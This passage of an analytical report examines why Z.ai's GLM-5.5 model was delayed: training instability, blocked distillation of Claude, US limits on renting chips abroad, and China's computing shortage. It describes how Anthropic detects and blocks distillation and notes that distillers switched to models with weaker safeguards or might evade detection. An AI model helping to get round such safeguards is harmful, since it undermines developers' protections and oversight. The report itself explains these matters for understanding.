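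Moonshot, however, is a good counterexample to the argument about data. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter, and then built an even larger model. According to genaiassembling's summary, the K3 technical report takes nearly the opposite view to Tang's. It argues that if open developers keep applying better post-training to base models of about a trillion parameters, their results will converge and the gap to the strongest closed models will widen.

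Z.ai may have changed less between August and November than it seems. Tang said on the same call that the next base model would be larger, and it was already in training. He was defending the decision to stay with the January base for more than half a year, which was separate from the decision about how large to make its successor. He objected to adding parameters without changing anything else.

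Z.ai also planned other changes, starting with the architecture. Moonshot reports that changes in design, data and training method made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing into ability. A gain like that makes a larger model worthwhile on the same budget. The broker CLSA read Z.ai's plans this way in a July note on CNFOL, expecting post-training to drive progress in the short term and the new architecture to prepare for the next increase in pre-training.

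Z.ai could also get more training data from images and video, which a text-only model cannot use. It was also experimenting with data that its models generate by playing against themselves and that other models check before training. Ke Yang reports that Liu described this on the August call as part of a plan for "fully self training". GLM-5's team, by contrast, strictly filtered AI-generated text out of its mathematics and science material.

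Z.ai also changed its tone on computing power. On a call on 16 September, it said that model companies must be resolute about scaling. TMTPost's *智谱披露算力Scaling模型* (2026) reports the company's calculation that 30 billion yuan would buy about 100,000 P of computing power, where one P is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Z.ai would reserve 40% of it for training and research. If Z.ai meant the usual 16-bit precision, that share roughly equals 40,000 H100s and could finish the training run in 26 days, even under the high assumption. But 30 billion yuan is fourteen times what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of the year. This is the computing power Z.ai would like to have, and the calculation shows how much Tang's case for a moderate size depended on a shortage of chips.

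Z.ai has never said why it chose 3 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion is a plausible reason, but K3 came out only six weeks before the August call. Z.ai therefore either chose the size before it saw K3 or chose it in a hurry.

### What goes wrong in very large training runs

Developers monitor a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss should fall steadily, but sometimes it jumps because a number inside the model has grown out of control and the next updates to the parameters have made the model worse. The loss may recover from a small jump on its own, but after a large one the team has to go back to a saved copy of the model, change something and repeat days of work.

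Training instability often begins in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token matters for the present one. It gives each pair of tokens a score, and the scores can grow without limit. Moonshot encountered this kind of instability when using Muon, a method for computing updates to the model's weights that gets more out of each token. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a way to limit the scores. With this fix, K2 was trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

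Z.ai also uses Muon but found a different fix. A model computes its attention in several parallel units, called heads, and for GLM-5 Z.ai applied Muon to each head separately rather than to all of them together. The scores then stayed stable without a limit on them. Moonshot uses a similar method in K3. Z.ai therefore began work on GLM-5.5 with a fix for one of the best-known problems, though it had tested that fix only at 744 billion parameters.

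Larger models bring other sources of instability. In K3, each token passes through a long chain of multiplications, and the intermediate values could grow out of control. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, explains that Moonshot added steps to rescale these values and replaced a standard component with one whose output cannot exceed 100. When Moonshot started from an existing image-reading component, the corrections became severely uneven, and the team had to train a new one from scratch. Z.ai planned to add images and a new architecture to its largest model at the same time.

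Mixture-of-experts models can use their experts unevenly. The routing component learns which experts to choose, and an expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster and so receives still more. Other experts are rarely used, and the developer has paid for parameters that learn little. The imbalance also wastes time, because the experts are on different chips and all the chips must wait for the busiest one.

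The usual remedy is to penalize uneven routing, but too strong a penalty sends tokens to the wrong experts, and one that is too weak has no effect. With 896 experts, Moonshot found it very hard to set the right strength. It now calculates the adjustment for each expert directly from the distribution of routing scores, and keeps a few spare copies of busy experts so that every chip gets the same amount of work. Moonshot wrote in its announcement that at this level of sparsity "routing and optimization become first-order challenges". GLM-5 has 256 experts, so if Z.ai reached 3 trillion parameters by adding several hundred more, it would have faced the same difficulty for the first time.

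Hardware failures are more predictable. All the chips in a run work in step, so one broken chip or cable can stop thousands of them. Meta's technical report on Llama 3, a dense model from 2024, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or almost eight a day. A well-prepared team restarts within minutes from a recently saved copy of the model. A team with less reliable chips or less practice loses more time, and the lost time grows with the length of the run.

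The choice of chips could make this worse, but it is unclear which ones Z.ai used. A Kuai Keji headline of 26 November presents good progress on more than ten thousand Chinese chips as news about GLM-5.5. The article, however, says that training on 10,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips was going well and that Z.ai expected the cluster to be fully working in 2027. GLM-5.5 was due in December, before then, so it could hardly depend on that cluster, which is more likely meant for later models.

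Small software faults can also disrupt post-training, as Z.ai found with GLM-5. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another learns from them, and both must treat the text in the same way. GLM-5's indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, but the fast software for this selection sometimes picked different tokens when run twice on the same input. With this software, the model's performance collapsed after only a few steps of training. The team switched to a slower program that always gives the same result, and the problem disappeared. The repair was easy once the cause was known, but finding such a cause can take weeks that nobody has planned for.

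### The leaked remark about training problems

The only direct sign that something of this kind happened to GLM-5.5 is the remark in the October notes that Z.ai had recently solved training problems. The remark is plausible, since a team that quadruples its model's size, adopts a new architecture and adds images should expect problems.

The remark is weak evidence for the same reason. Almost any team could truthfully say it about almost any large run, and a forger could invent it without inside knowledge. The notes leave out what the problem was, how long it lasted and whether Z.ai had to repeat any training. The remark also appears in support of the prediction that the model would reach the level of Claude Fable 5, and an expert who wants to reassure investors has a reason to say that the difficulties are over.

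If the remark is true, a problem solved by mid-October could still have used up the time Z.ai needed for a November release, and the expert might not yet have seen the consequences. But the expert still expected a release within about two weeks. If that expectation was well founded, the cause of the delay came later. The remark is consistent with a new technical problem, disappointing results in post-training, a lack of chips for serving the model, or one of the American measures.

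Z.ai's history gives some support to an ordinary explanation for the delay. GLM-4.5 was also late, because the company changed its plans. According to 36Kr, Z.ai decided at an emergency strategy meeting in May 2025 to combine three lines of development in one model, and the release slipped to July. The company's success in programming began with that model.

Reuters' source attributed the delay only "partly" to distillation safeguards, so technical trouble could explain the rest. The two causes can also overlap. A team that cannot get good training examples from a stronger model has to produce its own, and outsiders cannot distinguish those extra months of work from a difficult training run.

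## Whether blocked distillation slowed the training

The only reason Reuters' source gave for the missed November date was that American developers had become better at stopping distillation. Anthropic has published fairly detailed accusations that Z.ai collected output from its Claude models in the summer of 2026 for training, and Anthropic's strongest safeguards arrived at about the time Z.ai would have wanted such data for GLM-5.5. But nobody has shown how much of this data Z.ai planned to use. The evidence that Z.ai used distillation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that losing access delayed the model.

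### How distillation works

A developer decides which abilities its own model, the "student", should learn, and writes a large number of prompts that call for them. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the responses. For a programming task, the record may contain the finished code, the commands the teacher ran, the errors it met and how it fixed them. The most valuable part is often the reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The student can learn a method from the reasoning that applies to other problems, rather than just the one solution given in the answer.

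The developer then filters the collection. It can run code against tests, compare mathematical answers with known results and have another model grade the rest. The student then learns to predict the teacher's remaining text token by token. The method is the same as in pre-training, but there is far less text and it is chosen far more carefully. This usually happens at the start of post-training.

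A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, describes developers who collected Claude's answers for direct training and others who had Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and it is uncontroversial when a company uses its own models. Z.ai used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers in the last step of that model's training. The dispute is about training on another company's model without permission. Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in China, calls large, covert campaigns of this kind "illicit distillation".

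Losing access to a teacher model would hurt post-training much more than pre-training, mainly because post-training uses far less data. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Z.ai. If each contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 34 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token pre-training corpus. Z.ai would hardly miss that much text in pre-training, but 34 billion well-chosen tokens would be a lot for post-training.

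A teacher model also saves computing power. Suppose a model completes a difficult software repair once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, so the team has to run about 1,000 attempts to get one. If worked examples from a stronger model raise the success rate to one in ten, a success takes only about ten attempts. A team without those examples can start with easier tasks, hire programmers to write solutions or run more attempts. All of these take time, and running more attempts also takes chips, which Z.ai was short of.

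### What the American developers did

Since releasing its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning and shown users a summary. It accused DeepSeek of improper distillation in January 2025. It made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Anthropic has published more about its methods.

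Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account data and tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against them together. It also uses classifiers, models that screen traffic, to detect requests meant to extract Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic is confident that a request belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the request and bans the accounts. It can also require proof of identity. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has restricted what new accounts can do with conversations that contain the hidden original reasoning.

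According to Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the restriction on new accounts applies to those opened after 31 August 2026. Xu also reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards that wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

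These measures seem to have worked. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post of 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by Reuters, quotes the company's more exact wording, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so a distiller that learned to evade detection would look like one that had stopped. The figure also covers all distillers together, so Z.ai's own loss could be larger or smaller.

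Anthropic also tested how much the hidden reasoning helps a distiller. According to Xu, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. A student trained on summaries solved 71.8%, so it failed about 44% more often. That is a serious loss for a company that sells its models mainly to programmers, but a student that solves over 70% of the problems is still capable. How much Z.ai would have lost depends on how well its model could do without help from Claude, and by the autumn Z.ai's models were already good at programming.

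### The evidence that Z.ai distilled

In February 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, but did not yet accuse Z.ai. The newsletter Latent Space noted at the time that Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team were missing from the list. Z.ai may have built GLM-5 without distilling Claude on a large scale, or Anthropic may not have detected the distillation.

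Anthropic made the accusation against Z.ai on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them, totalling about 190 million exchanges. Z.ai's share is just under 2%, but that figure is misleading because the counts cover very different periods. The daily averages in the table, which treat May to July as 92 days, give a better comparison.

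| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Z.ai's daily rate was close to Moonshot's but only about an eighth of Alibaba's. Anthropic may have chosen the 17 days because they were unusually busy.

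Anthropic also said that over ten days in June, Z.ai used 273 fraudulent accounts to record the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, then had Claude clean up the records for training GLM models. According to Anthropic, most of the more than 3 million exchanges in those ten days were for the cleaning. Claude may have handled the same piece of reasoning more than once, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the number of training examples.

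According to Anthropic, Z.ai also used Claude in post-training to grade other models' output, score and filter training data, write tasks, supply solutions and help build tests. Before GLM-5.3, Z.ai researchers turned public lists of software flaws into security puzzles and collected solutions from the best model of another American developer, which Anthropic did not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions.

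Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to specific companies with "high confidence", but it has not published the evidence that connects the 273 accounts to Z.ai. Some details make the attribution more believable because they suggest that Anthropic could read the traffic. For example, it reports that Z.ai employees switched to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards, and account data alone is unlikely to reveal a motive. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and outsiders cannot check its work.

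The US government had made a similar accusation two days earlier. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September, according to *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据* (Feng Yaren and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The agencies named Z.ai among six Chinese developers and said distillation was the core of their model development rather than an aid to it. The advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares what it finds with the authorities.

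Bo An, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the newspaper that the "core" claim did not fit the public evidence, whether or not the companies had used American models' output. He pointed to the efficient designs Chinese developers had used to make up for a shortage of chips. GLM-5's technical report describes a good deal of original engineering, which supports his view to some extent, but a company can design an original architecture and still take its training examples from a competitor.

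Z.ai is not known to have replied publicly to Anthropic. China's Commerce Ministry said on 9 September that the American allegations had no basis in fact or law, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to hold back Chinese companies. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) covered this statement alongside Anthropic's report. But the ministry was responding to the US government a day before Anthropic published, so it had not addressed the 273 accounts or Anthropic's other claims about Z.ai.

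Chinese documents could provide evidence that does not come from a competitor. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article of 17 November. Such a review can identify researchers who openly describe training on an American model's answers, but it is much less likely to expose a company that wants to keep its data sources secret. Papers and patents also usually describe finished work. Z.ai has published no technical report on GLM-5.5, so even clear evidence of distillation in an earlier project would not show what the company had planned for this one.

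### Z.ai's account of its own data

Z.ai explains its recent progress without mentioning American models. It credits GLM-5.3's gains to its own reinforcement learning, which used some ordinary programming problems that it had extended into longer engineering projects. Ke Yang reports that, on the August results call, Tang Jie said programming suits this approach because a computer can check whether a program runs, passes its tests and is free of a particular bug. The model can therefore practise without copying a teacher model's answers, and in the process it learns to divide up a task, use tools and recover from mistakes.

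Under Z.ai's plan for "fully self training", models would generate and check training data, and also help build the practice environments and improve the computing infrastructure.

If all this worked well enough, Z.ai could do without Claude. But reinforcement learning and distillation overlap more than Z.ai's description suggests. A person or a model has to write the tasks and grade the answers that ordinary software can't check, and Anthropic says that Claude did both for Z.ai. Z.ai has not said which models review its self-generated data. If Claude was one of them, blocking it would also have slowed the training that was meant to make Z.ai independent.

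The two companies also give different accounts of GLM-5.3's cybersecurity ability. Tang said that Z.ai was trying to extend its programming skills to cybersecurity. Since GLM-5.2, it had worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Anthropic says that Z.ai trained for cybersecurity on an American model's answers. Both can be true, since a developer can teach a model the basics from another model's solutions and then improve it through practice. Neither company has said how much each source contributed to GLM-5.3's gain, which one would need to know to judge how much losing American data would hurt its successor.

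### Testing the claim about the delay

The timing fits reasonably well. On the middle estimate given earlier, Z.ai could have had a base model around 10 October. It would then have started the main part of post-training just as Anthropic announced its 90 to 99% reduction. Z.ai could have collected data beforehand, but the tighter rules for new accounts had already come in at the end of August.

The size of the reduction also makes a delay plausible. In the summer, Z.ai collected 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days. At a tenth of that rate, the same number would take 170 days, and at a hundredth, more than four and a half years. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured the reduction in reasoning tokens across all distillers, not in exchanges with Z.ai. But if Z.ai's losses were anywhere near the average, it could not simply have waited for the data and would have had to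 find another source or change its training plan mid-project.

A person familiar with Moonshot gave Reuters a similar account, which is summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times. The person said Moonshot was finding it increasingly hard to get training data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and had begun to distil Google's and Meta's. This supports the claim that the safeguards caused trouble for Chinese developers in general, but it isn't evidence about GLM-5.5. Moonshot's move also shows that a developer blocked from distilling one company's models may be able to distil another's.

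According to Anthropic, Z.ai had already switched to other models once, after Claude Fable's safeguards against misuse spoiled the cybersecurity data it was trying to collect. GLM-5.3 still came out about when management had told analysts to expect it, so a block does not necessarily cause a noticeable delay. However, the safeguards became much stronger afterwards, so switching may have been harder in October.

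Z.ai also kept whatever data it had already collected. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. This implies that new safeguards cannot take back old data, so Z.ai could have used the reasoning it gathered from Claude Opus 4.8 in June to train GLM-5.5 in October.

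Old data from Opus would have been less useful for training a model meant to match Fable, which is a tier above. Reinforcement learning can take a student model beyond its teacher, but starting with a weaker teacher makes the work slower. The best argument for the insider's explanation is therefore that Z.ai needed better examples than it had, and the best American models had become much harder to learn from.

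How much this matters depends on what Z.ai wanted the examples for. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that the benefits are very uneven. A developer that has no training process of its own for a skill can gain a lot quickly from the leading model. But most distillation uses a model to process and refine data that the developer already has. Many models can do this, although one is usually the best.

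Anthropic's description of Z.ai largely fits the mundane kind, since most of the exchanges in June were for cleaning. Z.ai could have used GLM-5.3 for this, or Kimi K3, which outsiders can run on their own chips without any American company being able to block them, though the cleaning might have been somewhat worse. The reasoning of the best American models is much harder to replace, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it Z.ai still needed.

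Another reason for doubt is that Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the company could evidently still finish post-training a flagship. The release came 101 days after GLM-5.3, while the usual interval is about two months. Blocked distillation could be one reason for the longer wait, but Z.ai may equally have been saving its chips and engineers for GLM-5.5.

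The claim also depends on how far training had got. A shortage of post-training data can delay a release only once the base model is ready. If Z.ai needed the larger of the training runs considered earlier, pre-training would have lasted until about 27 November, and Z.ai would have missed its November date even with unlimited access to Claude. If the base model was ready in October, blocked distillation could account for several weeks of the delay, and perhaps all of it so far.

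The safeguards probably slowed Z.ai somewhat, because they took away something that, according to Anthropic, it had gone to considerable trouble to get. It is much less certain that they delayed it by a month. The insider was sensible to say "partly", and nothing that Anthropic, Z.ai or the US government has published supports a stronger word.

### What would settle it

Z.ai's data plan for GLM-5.5 would be the most direct evidence, because it would show how many post-training examples the company had meant to take from American models, how many it got and when it began to replace the rest. The insider's explanation would be very likely if half of the planned examples were from Claude, but hard to believe if only 2% were, unless those were the hardest tasks.

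Anthropic and OpenAI could help answer this question by publishing their counts for Z.ai from August to November. A steep fall in September or October, after many blocked attempts, would support the claim that blocking slowed the training. If Z.ai had already stopped trying by August, the later safeguards could hardly have slowed it. The October figure combines all the distillers, so it can't be used to tell which of these happened.

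A second insider would also help, particularly one who could describe the work the team had to redo. Once GLM-5.5 is out, researchers can look for traces of Claude's style in its answers, but these would show only that Z.ai had used Claude's output at some point, not that a shortage of it had caused a delay.

The simplest fact for Z.ai to disclose is when it finished the base model. An early October date would leave blocked distillation as a serious possibility, while a late November date would almost rule it out as the reason for missing that month.

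## Whether US limits on renting chips abroad caused the delay

The American rule on renting chips abroad came too late to explain why Z.ai missed its November date. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had another 90 days to get a licence. The rule could still push GLM-5.5 into 2027, as Reuters' source suggested. How likely that is depends mainly on how much of the training uses American chips in foreign data centres. A shortage of computing power inside China fits the dates better than the rule does, although Reuters' source did not mention one.

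### Who needs a licence

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, even chips that nobody could legally ship to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing, which would send its training data and receive the trained model.

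Chip sellers had less freedom. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop their existing activities.

The bureau's new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to advanced American chips in any data centre worldwide that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the rule also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. A company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of Z.ai would count as Chinese.

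Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the rule, which also covers indirect access. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, mentions one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Cornelißen writes that the chip supplier has to apply for the licence under the rule, while Constantin writes that the data centre does. Each is partly right, because who must apply depends on the situation.

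| Situation | Who needs the licence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends new chips to a data centre, knowing that it will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | The exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips | From 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre starts serving such companies after it has received its chips | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | From 19 November 2026 |
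| A data centre was already serving them before the rule appeared | The data centre | Within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027 |
| Someone sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, unless the chips are for a company with a US headquarters or parent | From 19 November 2026 |

If Z.ai was renting chips abroad before 19 November, its provider could keep serving it until mid-February while seeking a licence. Under the rule, a provider that fails to get one will "face future export restrictions", so the main penalty is losing access to new American chips. That is a serious threat to a company whose business is renting out the latest Nvidia hardware, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

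Officials will review applications case by case. This is less strict than the presumption of denial that applies to goods for Z.ai under the Entity List, but Z.ai's listing is unlikely to help a provider's application. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, but this exemption doesn't help a developer of language models.

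Providers also have little reason to expect lax enforcement. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it did not write.

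### What 750 chips can do

A "significant volume" is anything above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals the TPP of about 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer and faster B200s.

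This is far too little to train GLM-5.5. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100, 750 H100s would need 278 days for the smallest of the three assumed training runs, 741 days for the middle one and 1,389 days for the largest. Newer chips would not shorten these times much, because the threshold is based on total performance, so a customer could rent fewer of them.

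Memory is another obstacle. The 750 chips have 60 terabytes in total, and the parameters and correction records of a 3-trillion-parameter model would take up 36 to 48 terabytes before the chips processed any text.

The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A developer renting just under 750 H100s per site would need 14 sites to assemble 10,000. To pre-train a model across them, it would have to link the sites very closely, because all the chips have to exchange their corrections at every step.

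Some other work is easier to split between sites. In reinforcement learning, separate groups of chips can generate a model's attempts at a task and send only the results to a central cluster. Small experiments can run anywhere. Lawyers could argue about whether sites that only receive the same updated model count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider sending the bureau comments on how the rule adds up computing power.

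The two law firms also describe the customers slightly differently, Wiley as "an entity" and Morrison Foerster as "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre could supply ten Chinese developers with 500 H100s each. If it applies to all customers combined, supplying just two of them would exceed the limit. A cautious provider will assume the stricter reading, at least until the bureau clarifies the rule.

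The threshold leaves more room for running a model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3, a model about as large as GLM-5.5, on groups of at least 64 chips, and 750 chips would make eleven such groups. Z.ai could serve some foreign customers with them, but they would hardly be enough for the full-scale service it wants to offer from the first day.

### What is known about Z.ai's chips

Z.ai has plenty of Chinese chips for running its models. In August, LatePost reported that the company was using more than 100,000 of them to serve GLM-5.3-Flash, its smaller and cheaper model. The suppliers may be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, but Z.ai did not comment. In its technical documents, Z.ai wrote that these chips were comparable to mainstream Nvidia hardware in efficiency and cost per token, but it did not name the chips it was comparing.

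This does not imply a training cluster of 100,000 chips. When a company serves a model, each small group of chips answers requests largely independently of the others, so the company can use several brands of chip, and if one group fails, the rest keep working. Pre-training requires all the chips to work in step for weeks, with fast connections among them and software that few people have tested on Chinese hardware at that scale. If LatePost is right about the suppliers, Z.ai's chips come from three makers with different software, which would make it hard to use them all in one training run.

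Z.ai has also partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Constantin contrasts this with Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad to train its models. The comparison suggests that Z.ai is less exposed to the US limits, but Z.ai could also be renting chips abroad, and its data centre may not yet be large enough for its biggest training run. The cluster of 10,000 Huawei chips that Kuai Keji described in November was not due to be fully working until 2027.

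The strongest hint that Z.ai rents American chips abroad is the insider's forecast that a rule about foreign data centres will delay GLM-5.5. The insider presumably thinks that Z.ai uses such data centres or had planned to. The remark, as Reuters reported it, does not include the number or location of the chips, or distinguish training from serving customers. Middlemen like the one in Johor make such rentals hard to see from outside, since the developer's name need not be on the contract with the data centre.

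Which chips Z.ai used to train GLM-5 matters for the same reason. If it used Chinese chips, it had the software and experience to train a successor on them, and losing foreign chips would be an inconvenience. If it used Nvidia chips, losing them would mean learning a new system while training GLM-5.5, which would be risky.

### Whether suppliers withdrew before the rule

The rule took effect eleven days before the end of November. By then, a model due out that month should have finished its pre-training and most of its post-training. Until then, any provider renting chips to Z.ai was free to do so. The leaked notes gave an even earlier date, around the start of November. So the rule did not cause the first delay, unless providers began to act on it before it took effect.

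A provider that had to choose in October between a Chinese customer and an American one might well have preferred the American because of pending US limits on remote access to chips. The Information, citing two people familiar with the process, reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule was coming, and the House of Representatives had already passed a separate bill on remote access.

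The clearest sign of an early withdrawal came at the beginning of November, when Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia's sales departments and regional offices passed on the demand only orally, and it applied to customers everywhere, not only in Asia, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026).

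Under the 49% limit, a data centre with 10,000 chips could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that the guidance applied to new contracts and that it was uncertain whether Nvidia's partners had to follow it. A developer in the middle of a training run on chips it had already rented would probably not have been affected. One that needed more chips for the last stages of training, or for the launch, might have found that its usual provider had none available.

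*Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 12 November 2026) describes Chinese companies hurrying to rent chips before Washington could shut them out. This suggests that they could still rent chips abroad at that point. But a rush makes chips more expensive and harder to get, so a developer that needed extra capacity at short notice could have lost some time.

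All these reports concern Chinese customers as a group, not Z.ai specifically. In the leaked October notes, the supposed insider expected a release within about two weeks, so the plan could not have depended on new contracts in November. If the notes were genuine, whatever upset the schedule had either already happened without the supposed insider's knowledge or came from work that was under way by then. Early withdrawal by suppliers could have caused a few weeks' delay, but this explanation requires several assumptions, and nobody has shown that any of them holds for Z.ai.

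Reuters' source did not make this claim anyway, and mentioned the chip restrictions only as a possible cause of further delay.

### How the rule could push the launch into 2027

In theory, even a company that trained entirely on rented American chips had time to finish the middle training run. In the 90 days up to 17 February, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 1.6 times the work of the middle run and 86% of the largest one. If Z.ai had restarted pre-training from scratch on the day the rule took effect, it could have completed the middle run in mid-January, a month before its provider needed a licence.

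In practice the 90 days may be much less useful. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing the American broadcaster CNBC, reports that a week after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply "neoclouds", firms that mainly rent out AI chips, if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies. This condition is much stricter than the rule. A neocloud may legally rent a few hundred H100s to Z.ai without a licence, but by this account it could not buy new chips while doing so. It also could not wait until February if it had an order to place in December.

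The market showed signs of already adjusting. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. One would expect such a fall if some Chinese customers were leaving and American ones had not yet replaced them, but it could have other causes.

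If Z.ai's provider asked it to leave at the end of November, with the training unfinished, moving the model itself would be easy. Its parameters and correction records come to at most 48 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry to China in about eleven hours. The new rule also scraps the Biden-era controls on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

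Resuming the training on different chips would be the hard part. Engineers would have to rewrite the speed-critical parts of the software, divide the model differently among machines with different memory, and check that the new system updates the model in the same way as the old one. Small discrepancies can ruin a run, as Z.ai learned when a fast program that gave inconsistent results caused GLM-5's performance to collapse. A team that had prepared for the move might manage it in a few weeks, while an unprepared team might prefer to restart the training.

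Restarting the training run would lead to roughly the release dates that the insider mentioned. With a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s, a new run that began on 1 December would finish on about 26 January under the middle assumption, and post-training would push the release to the end of February or into March. Under the high assumption, pre-training alone would last until mid-March, and the release would follow in April at the earliest. Both cases fit the forecast of "the first quarter of 2027 or later", but so do many others, including an ordinary three-month delay, so the match only shows that the forecast is reasonable.

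Three days before Reuters published the insider's forecast, Yicai wrote that Z.ai's management expected to launch the model in December. On the day of the Reuters article, Kuai Keji relayed an executive's denial of the delay. If GLM-5.5 does come out in December, the rule will have had little or no effect on its release date.

### The shortage of computing power inside China

Z.ai could run short of chips even without the remote-access rule. On the August results call, Tang Jie gave limited computing power as one reason for keeping the old base model. Earlier that month, Z.ai had postponed developers' access to GLM-5.3. DeepSeek more than doubled its prices in August and blamed scarce computing power, according to LatePost. The price of its V4 Flash model rose from 2 yuan per million output tokens to 4.5 yuan, or 9 yuan at busy times.

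A developer with too few chips has to divide them between serving customers and training models. This is hard for Z.ai because most of its revenue comes from its online platform. Chips it moves to training stop bringing in revenue, and customers who get slow answers can switch to a competitor within minutes.

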